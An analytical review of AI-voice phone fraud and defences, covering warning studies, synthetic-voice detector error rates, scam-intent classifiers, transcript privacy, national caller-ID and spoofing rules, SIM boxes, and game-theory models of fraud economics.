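*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to warnings, which the 2025 study did not do despite its title. Its 98 participants listened to a staged call from a fake prosecutor and rated their suspicion at five stages. One group got no alerts, another got a single warning when the caller asked about the listener's finances, and the third got alerts throughout the call that predicted what the caller would say next.

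| Stage of the call | No alerts | One warning | Running alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller sets up a recorded "investigation" | 4.13 | 3.87 | 4.63 |
| Caller asks for financial information | 5.23 | 6.00 | 6.27 |
| Caller announces a summons | 4.43 | 5.63 | 5.73 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that one warning gives only temporary awareness, because they found no significant difference between people who got one warning and people who got none. This looks too pessimistic given the averages. In the last two stages, the single-warning group's average was much closer to the running-alert group's than to the no-alert group's, and about 33 people per group is too few to detect such small differences. Everyone also knew beforehand that the call might be a scam, and nobody could lose money, so we can't tell from the ratings how many people would have hung up on a real call.

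### Listening for traces of synthesis

A voice detector looks for marks that speech software leaves in the sound. Many synthesizers produce the final waveform with a neural network called a vocoder, which tends to leave faint irregularities. According to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), successful detectors often rely on traces above 8 kilohertz, which common phone compression removes. A traditional phone line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz. The remaining evidence is indirect and overlaps with natural differences between speakers.

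Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fake voices it misses equals the share of genuine voices it wrongly flags. A rate of 50 percent is no better than guessing.

*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) screens 36 measurable features of speech. Only four clearly separated fake voices from genuine ones, and all four described the first formant, the lowest resonance of the vocal tract, which lies within the range a phone line carries. *SENTRY* reports results for a detector that works on streaming audio. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tests eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish speech from ten recent synthesizers and voice converters.

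| Detector | Error rate, better audio | Error rate, compressed or phone-quality audio |
|---|---|---|
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 36 features | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| Sukhdeve and colleagues, 4 features | 17.0% | 22.9% |
| *SENTRY* (different recordings in each column) | 1.25% | 5.05% |
| Sharma and Wang, best of eight detectors | 26.7% | 29.5% |

Compression degraded the four-feature detector less than the other version, mainly because the four-feature detector was already worse on uncompressed audio. On compressed audio, the two performed about equally.

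New synthesizers look like the bigger problem. The best detector in the VoxENES test missed more than a quarter of the fakes even on unprocessed recordings, and four of the eight had overall error rates of 47 percent or higher. Every detector had an error rate above 41 percent on speech from one voice converter, Seed-VC. The results for processed audio should be read with some caution, because Sharma and Wang processed only the synthetic recordings. Adding white noise cut the best detector's error rate to 17.4 percent, but the detector may have been reacting to the noise.

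King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, identifies two basic difficulties. Detectors encounter unfamiliar synthesizers, and every detector will label some genuine speech as fake. A good lab score is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a phone call, where both difficulties apply and the audio is also compressed.

The most realistic test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people play legitimate and fraudulent callers to a call center, using real phones and speech synthesizers they chose. With the detector set to flag 1 percent of genuine voices as fake, the researchers' preferred system caught 88.2 percent of fakes that callers fed straight into the phone. The rate fell to 76.3 percent when callers played the fakes through a loudspeaker, probably because the room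 changes the sound again.

Training on fakes that had already passed through a phone call mattered more than the size of the model. A detector with 3.6 million parameters, a hundredth the size of the larger system, caught 89.4 percent of the fakes that were fed in directly. The researchers averaged results over 2 to 15 seconds of speech, which suits a live call. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) reports that most detectors assume the whole recording is available.

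The Microsoft data are private, and they predate the newest synthesizers, so the 88 percent figure may be out of date. Public tests on phone-quality audio are only starting. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, reports that the testing company Podonos has released phone-quality versions of its 4,524 test clips, but no results for them yet. *RTCFake* (2026) offers 600 hours of speech sent through popular calling platforms, whose noise suppression and echo cancellation also distort the voice.

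Compressed speech may become harder to tell from synthetic speech. Neural codecs, such as Google's Lyra, save bandwidth by using a neural network to rebuild the speech at the receiving end, much as a synthesizer's vocoder does. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that these codecs damaged detection more severely than ordinary compression did. If phone companies adopt them widely, recipients will hear machine reconstructions of genuine callers' voices too.

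People struggle to recognize AI callers, and they do worst when the voice comes from a commercial synthesizer or one based on a language model. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings from 138 systems and recognized fakes from these two kinds of synthesizer 61 to 66 percent of the time.

### When the voice really is synthetic

Suppose that in one day, fraudsters' voice agents place 100 calls in a city and lawful companies' agents place another 100. A perfect synthetic-voice detector flags all 200 calls, and half of them are fraud. If the lawful calls grow to 9,900, the detector still identifies every synthetic voice correctly, but only 1 percent of the calls it flags are fraud.

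Detecting a synthetic voice is still useful when the caller claims to be a particular person. If a mother's voice asks her son for bail money and the detector correctly finds it synthetic, he has a strong reason to hang up. A bank can use the same evidence when a caller claiming to be a customer asks to move money, which is the case Delgado and colleagues studied. But King points out that some people with motor neurone disease speak through a synthetic copy of their own voice, and a detector that locked them out of their bank accounts would do real harm.

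### Why intent is harder to hide

A fraudster can switch to a new synthesizer in an afternoon, but the scheme still has to get something from the victim, usually money, a code or access to a device. *An analysis of scam baiting calls* (Wood, Kepkowski and colleagues, 2023) covers 341 calls, 90 hours in all, in which YouTube hosts pretended to fall for scams. The scammers followed scripts. In social security scams, they claimed official authority, said the victim's social security number was under criminal investigation, and then asked for a fee to clear the victim's name.

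Software could tell the types of scam apart with 80 to 90 percent accuracy after one utterance and 92 to 98 percent after five or six. The calls averaged 91 utterances. All of them were scams, so the result doesn't show how quickly software could distinguish a fake bank call from a real one. Honest callers also ask for payment, as the flight agent did. A request is strong evidence of a scam only when it doesn't fit the caller's claimed role, such as when a bank asks for an authentication code.

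Scammers can reword everything that leads up to the request. *Scam Shield* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite scam messages in a neutral, professional tone while keeping the core of the offer. Three older models, prompted with a few examples, classified a test set of such messages with 59 to 78 percent accuracy. Training the weakest model on 20,000 messages, some reworded, raised its accuracy from 59 to 87 percent. Adding four simpler classifiers, which decided the cases they agreed on, raised the combined accuracy to 90 percent.

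Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, tested a system that retrieves similar confirmed scams and company policies before the model judges a message. Retrieval cut false positives from 17.2 to 3.5 percent. An operator can add a new scam to the collection without retraining the model. Both studies used written messages, and neither included an opponent that changed its wording during a conversation, as a voice agent can.

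Detection also varies by type of scam. The combined system in *Scam Shield* caught 98 percent of loan scams but only 73 percent of romance scams, which rely on emotion and mention money less. Romance scams best test the claim about intent because they can run for weeks. *PreScam* (2026) contains 11,573 conversations reconstructed from scam reports, and in many of them the manipulation builds gradually. In *Victim as a Service* (2025), bots that posed as victims exchanged messages with real scammers, and payment details appeared only after a median of 75 messages or more. The conversations often moved from one platform to another.

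A scammer might befriend a widower by phoning him every few days for a month, then text him an investment link. None of the calls contains a request, so a detector that judges each one separately would flag nothing. The scheme as a whole still depends on a request, but that request may never be made in a call. The bank that handles the payment may be the only party able to see the scam clearly.

Memory helps a detector catch scams whose clues are spread across a conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary, because processing every word eventually takes too much computation and keeping only the latest messages loses an early promise that the scammer exploits much later. Of the 126 scams the detector caught, 94 required reasoning about the conversation as a whole. On a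 phone, though, the same design would mean storing notes on weeks of private calls.

### Who else hears the call

A scam detector processes everything said on a call, including medical news and family arguments, even if it stores nothing. Sending transcripts to a large model in the cloud gives the best accuracy, but the company running the model receives them in readable form. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise called MASK (Modular Adaptive Sanitization Kit). Software on the phone removes private details before the transcript is sent, and the owner chooses how much to remove. The researchers tested several versions on transcripts of real Chinese calls with four large models.

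| What the cloud model receives | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Original transcript | 0.96–0.98 |
| Transcript with labels such as "[Name]" in place of personal details | 0.94–0.98 |
| Short summary written by a small model on the phone | 0.84–0.88 |
| Counts of telling words | 0.48–0.82 |
| Counts of personal details by type | 0.11–0.18 |

Replacing names and numbers with labels barely weakens scam detection, because the model can still follow the caller's story. Wang and colleagues report that this removed 100 percent of personal details, but they checked with the same kind of tools that did the removing, so a detail the tools missed would not be counted. The labels also leave the subject of the conversation intact, so a transcript about "[Name]'s" cancer treatment is still revealing, particularly if the phone sends it from an identifiable account.

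Running the whole detector on the phone avoids this problem but needs a smaller model. Without special training, the small models that Wang and colleagues tried were right only 62 to 79 percent of the time, and the worst wrongly flagged roughly three in four normal calls. Training can close much of the gap for a known scam. Kim and colleagues trained a model with about a billion parameters to detect Korean calls from fake prosecutors, raising its accuracy from 55 to 91 percent, though this result covers only one scam script.

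Google's Scam Detection for calls, introduced on Pixel phones in late 2024, runs on the phone itself. Google says it analyzes the conversation as it happens, without storing the audio or a transcript or sending either to Google. The feature was off by default at launch, and it beeps during the call so that the other person knows it is on. Google does not appear to have published how many scams it catches or how often it warns about honest callers.

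The beep also has a legal purpose. US federal law lets one party to a call record it, but about a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent. It is less clear how these laws apply to software that analyzes speech without keeping it, and that may depend on whether the words leave the phone. The app that Kim and colleagues designed asks the phone's owner, but not the caller, for permission to transcribe.

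### Keeping scammers on the line

Some defenders use voice agents to keep scammers on the phone longer. In November 2024 the British phone company O2 introduced Daisy, a voice agent that plays a chatty elderly woman and answers scammers' calls. O2 said that Daisy had kept some of them talking for 40 minutes. Apate, a company that grew out of Macquarie University in Australia, runs similar agents. Wood and colleagues, also at Macquarie, studied scam calls mainly to help such bots act as convincing victims.

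The time scammers spend on the line is weak evidence that the tactic reduces losses. A forty-minute call costs a gang $4 if it pays its workers $6 an hour, while an agent like Daisy would have cost nearly $8 at the prices in the 2024 experiment. The tactic helps only if the worker would otherwise have reached a real victim. It achieves even less against a scammer's voice agent, because the agent can hold many other conversations at the same time. Neither O2 nor Apate seems to have published a comparison showing that fewer people lost money.

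The information a bot collects may be more valuable than the scammer's time it wastes. A bot that plays along until the scammer names a bank account or cryptocurrency address gives banks and police something to act on, although the 75-message median suggests that this takes a long conversation.

Detecting scams is harder for a bot that answers its owner's own phone, because honest people call too. *Robot Operator* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which a household robot takes incoming internet calls, stalls the caller and checks the transcript in three-minute segments. The language model's prompt identifies callers as scammers, so a nurse calling with test results would get the same evasive answers. Liu and colleagues report no measure of the prototype's accuracy or of any fraud it prevented.

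## Comparing how countries protect their phone numbers

A scam detector protects one phone, but a regulator can protect every phone in a country by making phone companies check, hide or refuse certain numbers. Regulators have chosen quite different rules, which creates a natural experiment. It is a rough one because most countries changed several things within a year or two and they measure results differently. The US figures are counts of robocalls, the French ones are counts of complaints, and the British ones come mostly from surveys.

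| Country | Main rule | What happens to a spoofed call from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada | Providers sign calls (2021) | It may still ring, with a weak signature or none |
| France | Providers cut off calls they cannot authenticate (phased in from October 2024) and hide unverified French mobile numbers on calls from abroad (January 2026) | It fails, or rings as "No caller ID" if it shows a mobile number |
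| United Kingdom | Providers block calls from abroad that show UK landline numbers (January 2025) and will hide unverified UK mobile numbers (by July 2027) | It fails if it shows a landline number, but a mobile number can still appear |
| Italy | Providers reject calls from abroad disguised as Italian ones (November 2025) | It fails |
| Poland, Oman, Saudi Arabia | Providers ask a mobile number's operator whether the customer is abroad | It fails the check if the number's owner is at home |
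| Chile | Commercial callers must use the prefix 600 or 809 (August 2025) | No direct effect, but honest sellers are easier to recognize |

### Signing in the United States and Canada

The United States began requiring call signatures in June 2021, and Canada followed that November. Unwanted calls in the US have not fallen since, which suggests that signing alone does not stop them. Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that signing has "frankly, not been effective", citing a consumer group's average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the highest since 2019. That figure seems to cover only scam and telemarketing calls, since YouMail's total was over 4 billion a month.

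That is a fair judgment about the number of calls, but signing targets only spoofing. The FCC wrote in its 2025 draft on caller names that signing had reduced spoofing, and both claims could be true.

There is no comparable before-and-after count for Canada. Of the 33,373 calls that reached Canadian lines in the honeypot, 31 percent displayed a US number. The two countries share the country code 1, so a US number looks fairly ordinary on a Canadian phone, and either country would find it awkward to write a simple rule against foreign calls with domestic-looking numbers.

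### Why the border is hard to police

A gateway provider doesn't know the foreign caller, so its C-level signature is weak evidence about the number. A signature added abroad may not help either, because national systems differ. China put its own caller identification standard into effect in November 2024, and Britain has no signing system.

A country can instead refuse any call from abroad that displays one of its own numbers. This works reasonably well for landlines, although regulators have to make exceptions for cases such as overseas call centers working for domestic companies. It is harder to apply to mobile phones, because people take them abroad. Suppose a British woman on holiday in Kenya phones her sister in Leeds. If her phone uses a 4G or 5G calling connection, the Kenyan network sends the call through her British operator, which can confirm that she is its customer. On 2G or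 3G, the Kenyan network may hand the call to an international carrier. The call then reaches a British gateway that has no link to her operator, where it looks just like a fraudster's call showing a stolen British mobile number.

When a call from abroad shows a customer's mobile number, the gateway could ask her operator whether she is abroad, as gateways do in Poland, Oman and Saudi Arabia. In *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, decided against requiring this check. British customers can keep their number when they change operator, so a gateway might have to query several companies while the call waits. The alternative is a central database, which would list every British customer currently abroad and need very good security, because burglars could use it to find empty homes. Ofcom adds that some other countries have fewer operators, or license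 their gateways, which makes the checks easier to organize.

### France cuts off unsigned calls

France has gone furthest with call signing. A 2020 law requires operators to authenticate the calling number and cut off calls that fail the check. Virtually every operator now uses the system, according to *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025) by Arcep, the French telecoms regulator. The same rule in the United States today would cut off nearly half of all calls.

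Arcep's *Combatting scam calls* shows that reports of spoofing nevertheless rose from 531 in 2023 to more than 19,000 in 2025, while France was introducing the strictest signing rule of any country in the table. I would not conclude from this that spoofing itself became 36 times as common, and regulators elsewhere shouldn't either.

The reports come from people who choose to use Arcep's complaints site, which may have become better known. Many come from people whose numbers fraudsters had displayed and who then got angry calls from strangers. If the signing rule pushed fraudsters from invented numbers to real people's mobile numbers, such complaints would rise even if spoofed calls became rarer.

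Survey figures don't settle the comparison between countries. In Arcep's *Observatoire de la satisfaction client (internet et mobile)* (2026), 43 percent of consumers said they had been victims of number spoofing in the previous three months. It is hard to believe that so many had their own numbers spoofed, so some had probably just received a spoofed call.

According to Arcep, operators let through calls from abroad with French mobile numbers because they could not always tell a French traveler's call from a spoofed one. Since January 1, 2026, they have had to display "No caller ID" on such calls if they can't authenticate them. More than 80 percent of calls from roaming French customers already passed authentication at the end of 2025, so the rule hides the number on fewer than one in five of these calls.

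Arcep also requires operators to prevent bad signatures at the source. They must list in each customer's contract the numbers the customer may display and technically block any others. The block matters more than the list because it doesn't rely on the customer's honesty. Later that January, Arcep opened an enquiry into every operator that assigns French numbers to find out who was carrying the spoofed calls.

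Some spoofed calls still get through in France. *Des escrocs usurpent le numéro de commissariats pour piéger… les policiers* (Loupia, 2026) describes calls to French police officers from a supposed colleague at a nearby station, with the station's number on the screen and a siren in the background. The caller wants the officer to release an immobilized vehicle. The national police have ordered officers to hang up and call back on a number they have looked up themselves. Police stations generally have landlines, so hiding mobile numbers would not stop these calls. Some operator is probably signing or passing on calls it shouldn't.

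The 2026 complaint totals will also be hard to interpret, because France banned telemarketing without prior consent in August. *Démarchage téléphonique* (Loupia, 2026) reports that calls were continuing three months later. One company paid €75 for each of 3,377 calls in home energy renovation, a sector where cold calling is banned outright. The total was about €253,000, against a legal maximum of €375,000.

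### Britain and Italy block at the border

In its *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024), Ofcom decided against signing calls. It argued that signing would do too little against scam calls from overseas and would be complex, costly and slow to introduce (Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls and texts*). The US and French records support the first argument fairly well.

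Since January 29, 2025, Britain has required providers to block calls from abroad that falsely display UK landline numbers, instead of requiring them to sign calls (Ofcom's *New blocking requirements to protect consumers from scam calls from abroad*, 2025). Some companies had started blocking earlier. BT said it stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month, and TalkTalk reported a 65 percent drop in complaints about scam calls (Commsrisk's *UK Adopts New Rules to Stop CLI Spoofing but Not STIR/SHAKEN*). Both figures are the companies' own, and Commsrisk is a trade site that is openly skeptical of signing.

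Ofcom's surveys offer the best nationwide comparison. In February 2025, 42 percent of phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months (Ofcom, 2025). Most of that period fell before the rule took effect. A year later, the figure was 37 percent. The drop is encouraging but small, and blocking was not the only change. O2, for example, now uses AI to flag more than 50 million suspected scam calls a month.

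Altwlkany and colleagues report that Italian operators have rejected an average of 7.5 million disguised calls a day since November 19, 2025, or roughly one for every eight residents. Dialing software may try again after a rejection, so the number of people spared a call is probably much lower. The count also excludes the calls that replaced the blocked ones.

### Hiding the number instead of blocking the call

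Britain's landline rule did not protect mobile numbers from spoofing. Ofcom collected data from the country's mobile operators and found about six times as many calls from abroad displaying British mobile numbers as calls made by the operators' own roaming customers. The ratio ranged from four to thirteen between operators. Some of the excess is legitimate, since some internet phone services give freelancers a mobile number and place their calls from a foreign data center. Ofcom still thinks criminals probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of calls from abroad with spoofed British mobile numbers each year.

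By July 15, 2027, British providers must therefore withhold the number on these calls unless it arrives by a route that verifies it. Ofcom chose this over blocking the calls because blocking would cut off genuine travelers. A second proposal would have routed more travelers' calls through their home networks so that their numbers could be shown again. Ofcom dropped it because 2G and 3G roaming is declining and the cost would outlast the benefit.

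How much hiding the number will help depends on whether people answer.

| What the phone shows | UK phone users likely to answer, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| An unfamiliar UK mobile number | 24% |
| A withheld number | 17% |
| An unfamiliar foreign number | 8% |

If people behave as they say, hiding the number would reduce the calls a fraudster gets answered by a bit less than a third, and showing that the call came from abroad would reduce them by two thirds. Ofcom notes that phones can display only a few standard messages, so a label such as "suspected scam" would be difficult. Hiding numbers would also affect honest callers, because some customers automatically reject withheld numbers, and health services withhold theirs to protect patients' privacy.

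### What the United States proposes for foreign calls

The FCC's 2025 proposal to mark calls from abroad resembles the last row of that table. Companies between the gateway and the recipient's provider would have to pass the mark on unaltered, and providers that block calls using analytics would have to consider a call's foreign origin. The FCC also asked whether to ban spoofed US numbers on calls from abroad.

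Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners* cautions that a gateway may not know where a call started, because calls now cross several countries over shared internet connections. The FCC is considering a dedicated area code for foreign calls, which would be easy to recognize. But many companies answer and place US customer service calls from offshore centers under a US number, and a ban on foreign calls using US numbers would affect them as well as fraudsters.

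In a separate 2026 notice on call centers, the FCC asks whether to require a bond from providers that bring foreign calls into the country, or to impose a tariff on them, according to tlp.law's *FCC Releases Adopted NPRM on New Requirements for Customer Service Call Centers* (2026). The bond seems better because a tariff would fall equally on fraudulent and legitimate calls, while a provider would lose its bond only if it carried illegal traffic. Existing penalties work in a similar way but come late. In April 2026 the FCC proposed a $4.5 million fine against Voxbeam, a gateway provider, for allegedly accepting calls, including suspected bank impersonations, from a foreign company missing from the Robocall Mitigation Database (Roth Jackson's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider*).

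The FCC does not appear to have turned any of these proposals on foreign calls into a rule by early December.

### Where blocked callers go

British providers told Ofcom that scammers seemed to be replacing spoofed landline numbers with mobile ones after the 2025 rule. France's protections also had a gap for mobile numbers. Even after a country blocks spoofed mobile numbers, a foreign gang can still obtain genuine domestic ones.

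Scammers can get around these protections with a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards. A foreign call reaches the box over the internet, and the box places it again as an ordinary mobile call from one of its SIMs. The call bypasses the international gateway and comes from a real number, so border blocks, roaming checks and signatures don't catch it. Ofcom acknowledges that its new rule won't stop scammers who use British SIMs in "SIM farms" and then discard them.

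The mobile operator is in the best position to find a SIM box, because it can see dozens of SIMs that stay in one place and make calls all day but hardly ever receive any. Identity checks on SIM buyers also help, and lawmakers in several African countries have moved to require them. In South Africa, an INTERPOL operation led to 40 arrests and the seizure of more than 1,000 SIM cards. Altwlkany and colleagues don't say what the cards were for, but there were more than 25 for each person arrested, which is more than most people need for personal use. A SIM box also requires equipment in the country, and usually someone to look after it, so local police can reach it more easily than the source of a spoofed call from abroad.

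Callers can also move the conversation from the phone network to a messaging app. In Japan, where losses to phone fraud reached about $900 million in 2025, victims typically get an international call and then move to a video chat on Line. "WhatsApp" was among the ten most frequent words in the honeypot's Polish recordings, and one of the largest groups of English-language calls outside the United States offered a loan and mentioned a WhatsApp link. Ofcom's rules on displayed numbers don't apply to WhatsApp calls. These schemes start with a phone call, so blocking it does some good, but counting only phone calls misses fraud that starts inside the app.

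### A worldwide problem or a US one

Altwlkany and colleagues studied this question with a honeypot covering 65 countries. US lines made up only about a tenth of the total but received 95.1 percent of the calls. Each available US number got 692.6 calls on average over the collection period, about 163 times the average of 4.25 for numbers elsewhere.

The direction is surely right, but the ratio is shakier than it looks:

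- The calls reached 240,163 different US numbers, while the honeypot held about 12,000 on an average day. The numbers must have turned over quickly, and some may have had recent owners whose callers were still trying to reach them. The researchers do not explain the difference.
- They deleted every calling number that appeared only once, to protect people who had misdialed. This also deletes any spoofer who shows a new number on each call.
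- They treated all the other countries as one group. Just over half of the calls outside the United States went to British lines, and without a count of lines per country, nobody can say whether Britain had a high rate or just many lines.

The study therefore can't show which country's defenses work best. The country that has signed calls the longest gets the most calls, but it was also the most attractive target before it began signing. Only 119 calling numbers appeared in both the US and the international records, so the campaigns seem to be largely separate. A rule that works on one set of callers may not work on the other.

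### Which measures depend on how the caller talks

Signing, cutting off unsigned calls, border blocking, roaming checks and the search for SIM boxes all act on the call's number and route, so they apply equally to a voice agent, a recording or a person, however well the agent talks. The French police order to hang up and call back does not depend on the caller's voice either, provided the officer follows it.

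How well hidden numbers and foreign-call marks work depends partly on what the caller says. They make people less likely to answer, but an agent that does get an answer can explain away the missing number. It could plausibly claim to be calling from a hospital, because real hospitals withhold their numbers.

Language may have protected some countries from scam calls, even without rules. English accounted for 59 percent of the honeypot's recordings outside the United States, and a gang needs fluent speakers to hold conversations in Danish or Czech. Voice agents remove much of that difficulty. It's unclear how strong the protection was, since Japan's losses to phone and social media fraud in the first half of 2025 were 2.6 times those of a year earlier, and about 80 percent of the fraud calls came from abroad. A country that gets few scam calls today should be careful about crediting its border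 rules if its language could be part of the reason.

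## Working out whether attackers and defenders reach a stable balance

Fraudsters adapt to every defense described so far, and defenders adapt in turn. The two sides are in a stable balance, or Nash equilibrium, when neither can gain by changing its tactics while the other's stay the same.

A stable balance can include a great deal of fraud. If checks cost phone companies more than they save, and gangs already call everyone they can reach, neither side has a reason to change. A balance with hardly any fraud can be just as stable if a gang would lose money on each extra call.

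### The profit on one more call

Profit per attempt = (chance of passing filters × chance of an answer × chance of success × take) − cost per attempt − (cost of an identity ÷ calls it lasts)

The take is what the fraudster gets from a successful call. An identity is whatever lets the caller onto the network, usually an account and a phone number. It lasts until a provider or filter stops calls made with it.

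Suppose that half of a gang's calls pass the filters, one in ten of those gets an answer, and one answered call in a thousand brings in $1,000. The gang then finds one victim in 20,000 calls and earns an average of $0.05 per call (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.001 × $1,000). Each call, answered or not, costs $0.03, slightly less than the voice agent in the earlier cost example. A $20 identity that lasts 1,000 calls adds $0.02 per call, so the gang breaks even.

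If identities last only 500 calls, the gang loses $0.02 per attempt. A more fluent voice agent can make these calls profitable. If it raises the chance of success by half, revenue rises to $0.075 per attempt, and the gang breaks even once an identity lasts about 444 calls. The table changes one term at a time.

| Change | Revenue per attempt | Cost per attempt, without the identity | Calls an identity must last to break even |
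|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.050 | $0.030 | 1,000 |
| Fluency raises success by half | $0.075 | $0.030 | 444 |
| Take rises to $1,835 | $0.092 | $0.030 | 324 |
| Cost per attempt halves | $0.050 | $0.015 | 571 |
| An identity costs $40 | $0.050 | $0.030 | 2,000 |
| Filters stop 60% of calls instead of 50% | $0.040 | $0.030 | 2,000 |
| 7% of people answer instead of 10% | $0.035 | $0.030 | 4,000 |
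| Filters stop 70% of calls | $0.030 | $0.030 | Cannot break even |

Small improvements look decisive here because the gang makes no profit under the starting assumptions. If it took $1,835 from each victim, the median loss that phone fraud victims reported in 2025, filters would have to stop about 84 percent of calls instead of 70 percent to make calling unprofitable even if identities were free.

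A gang that breaks even after paying its workers can keep making calls indefinitely, but a new gang has little reason to start.

A fraudster who can spoof any number pays nothing for an identity, so the last term is zero. The gang in the example would then earn $0.02 on every attempt, no matter how quickly filters blocked each number. Authentication helps by pushing fraudsters toward accounts and numbers they have to pay for.

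Revenue per call is very uncertain. The earlier estimate from reported losses was about two cents, and Megaw's $2 billion, spread over 29.6 billion scam robocalls and texts, gives about seven. Both leave out unreported losses. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites Federal Trade Commission figures of $12 billion in reported fraud losses in 2024 and up to $195.9 billion once underreporting is included. If phone scams were underreported to the same degree, the seven cents would become about $1.10, and a $20 identity would pay for itself in about 19 calls, so shortening its life from 1,000 calls to 500 would hardly matter.

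The success rate also determines how much call screening helps. In the earlier example, each conversation cost a gang $1.82 when every phone screened its calls. If each success brought in $1,000, the gang would need one success in about 550 conversations to cover that cost. Screening would therefore make a gang that succeeds once in a thousand conversations lose money, but would have little effect on one that succeeds once in fifty.

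### Why checks lapse when they work

Providers decide how hard it is to get an identity, and their incentives resemble those in the inspection game, a standard model of law enforcement. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes a version in which a citizen chooses whether to commit a crime and an inspector chooses whether to pay for an inspection.

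Here the citizen is a caller opening an account and the inspector is the phone company. An account that lasts 2,000 calls would earn the gang in the example $40, or $20 after the cost of the identity. If the provider checks the account and closes it before the first call, the gang loses its $20. A check costs the provider $10, and each fraudster it catches saves it $200 in penalties and complaints. (These figures are illustrative.)

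If the provider checked every account, no fraudster would apply and the checks would be wasted, but if it checked none, every fraudster would apply. The two sides therefore reach a balance only when both mix their choices. The provider checks half the accounts, which leaves a fraudster with an even chance of gaining or losing $20. Five percent of accounts are fraudulent, because at that rate a $10 check saves the provider $10 on average.

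Each side's behavior therefore depends on the other side's costs and gains, with some surprising results.

| Change | Accounts the provider checks | Accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% |
| A caught fraudster also forfeits a $60 deposit | 20% | 5% |
| Fluent agents raise the gang's success by half | 78% | 5% |
| A check costs $5 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Catching a fraudster saves the provider $1,000 | 50% | 1% |
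| Catching a fraudster saves less than the check costs | None | Every fraudster who applies gets in |

The deposit only lets the provider check fewer accounts. Tsebelis (1990) similarly found that, under a wide variety of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. In this game, penalties work when imposed on the provider, because they make checking worthwhile. The last row seems close to the situation of a carrier that earns money from fraudulent calls and has little fear of a fine.

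Real providers and gangs don't calculate equilibrium rates, but they can learn from experience. Ishikawa and Fontanari modeled players who copy others who have done better. In very large populations, crime and inspection rose and fell around the balance without settling. When fraud falls below 5 percent, checks cost more than they save, so providers cut back and fraud rises again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version that settles at one stable mix because the inspector responds directly to the visible crime rate. Phone companies often learn of fraud months late, so cycles seem more likely for them.

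Ishikawa and Fontanari also found that harsh penalties do suppress crime in small populations, where chance can wipe out a strategy. Light penalties worked too, and intermediate ones worked worst. But the size of the penalty stopped mattering when citizens vastly outnumbered inspectors. Callers far outnumber phone companies, so there's little reason to rely on harsher sentences alone to reduce fraud.

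A provider can deter fraud by committing to checks even when fraud is rare. In the example, a gang that knows the provider always checks 60 percent of accounts loses an average of $4 per application, so it stays away. No provider would keep paying for those checks voluntarily, since they would rarely catch anyone. This is a good argument for making vetting a legal duty, as the FCC has proposed. The regulator must then inspect the providers, which is the same game with far fewer parties to watch.

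### Filters that learn and callers that adapt

In the inspection game, a check always catches the fraudster, but filters make mistakes, and attackers study them. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this as a game between an email filter and a spammer who could alter messages but lost some payoff by doing so.

A spam-filtering experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter, which classified each message by its words, missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked two legitimate ones. When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A filter designed to account for the added words missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the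 adapted filter missed 164.

The researchers then let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting, and the two never reached a balance. The spammer added words that the filter treated as signs of legitimate mail. The filter adapted and stopped treating them that way, so the spammer dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The filter's performance alternated between two levels, but it did significantly better than an ordinary filter in every round. A defense can therefore be useful even if the two sides never stop adapting.

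In the experiment, each word the spammer added used up part of a budget. A voice agent can reword what it says with almost no effort, but new accounts, numbers and carriers take money or time to get. A filter that gives clues from accounts, numbers and carriers more weight than wording may still face cycles of adaptation, but the gang would have to spend money or time on each one.

### Signals that cost a liar more

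A recipient can also judge a call by a signal from the caller, such as a human voice, a sensible reason or a verified name. A signal separates honest callers from dishonest ones if honest callers can easily send it and dishonest ones either can't send it or would lose too much by doing so.

*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example in which a professor writes recommendation letters for strong and typical students. A weak letter takes no effort, and a strong one takes effort worth 4 points. In equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for all the strong students and half the typical ones, and the employer takes a strong letter seriously two thirds of the time. If AI cuts the effort to 1 point, the employer takes a strong letter seriously only one sixth of the time, because if it did so more often, the professor would write one for every student. The professor's payoff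 falls from 1.33 to 0.33 points, even though strong letters have become easier to write.

Similarly, a polite, fluent answer to "Who's calling, please?" used to take a person's time but now costs a few cents. If recipients respond as the employer does, they will mostly ignore such answers, and clinics as well as fraudsters will lose patients' attention.

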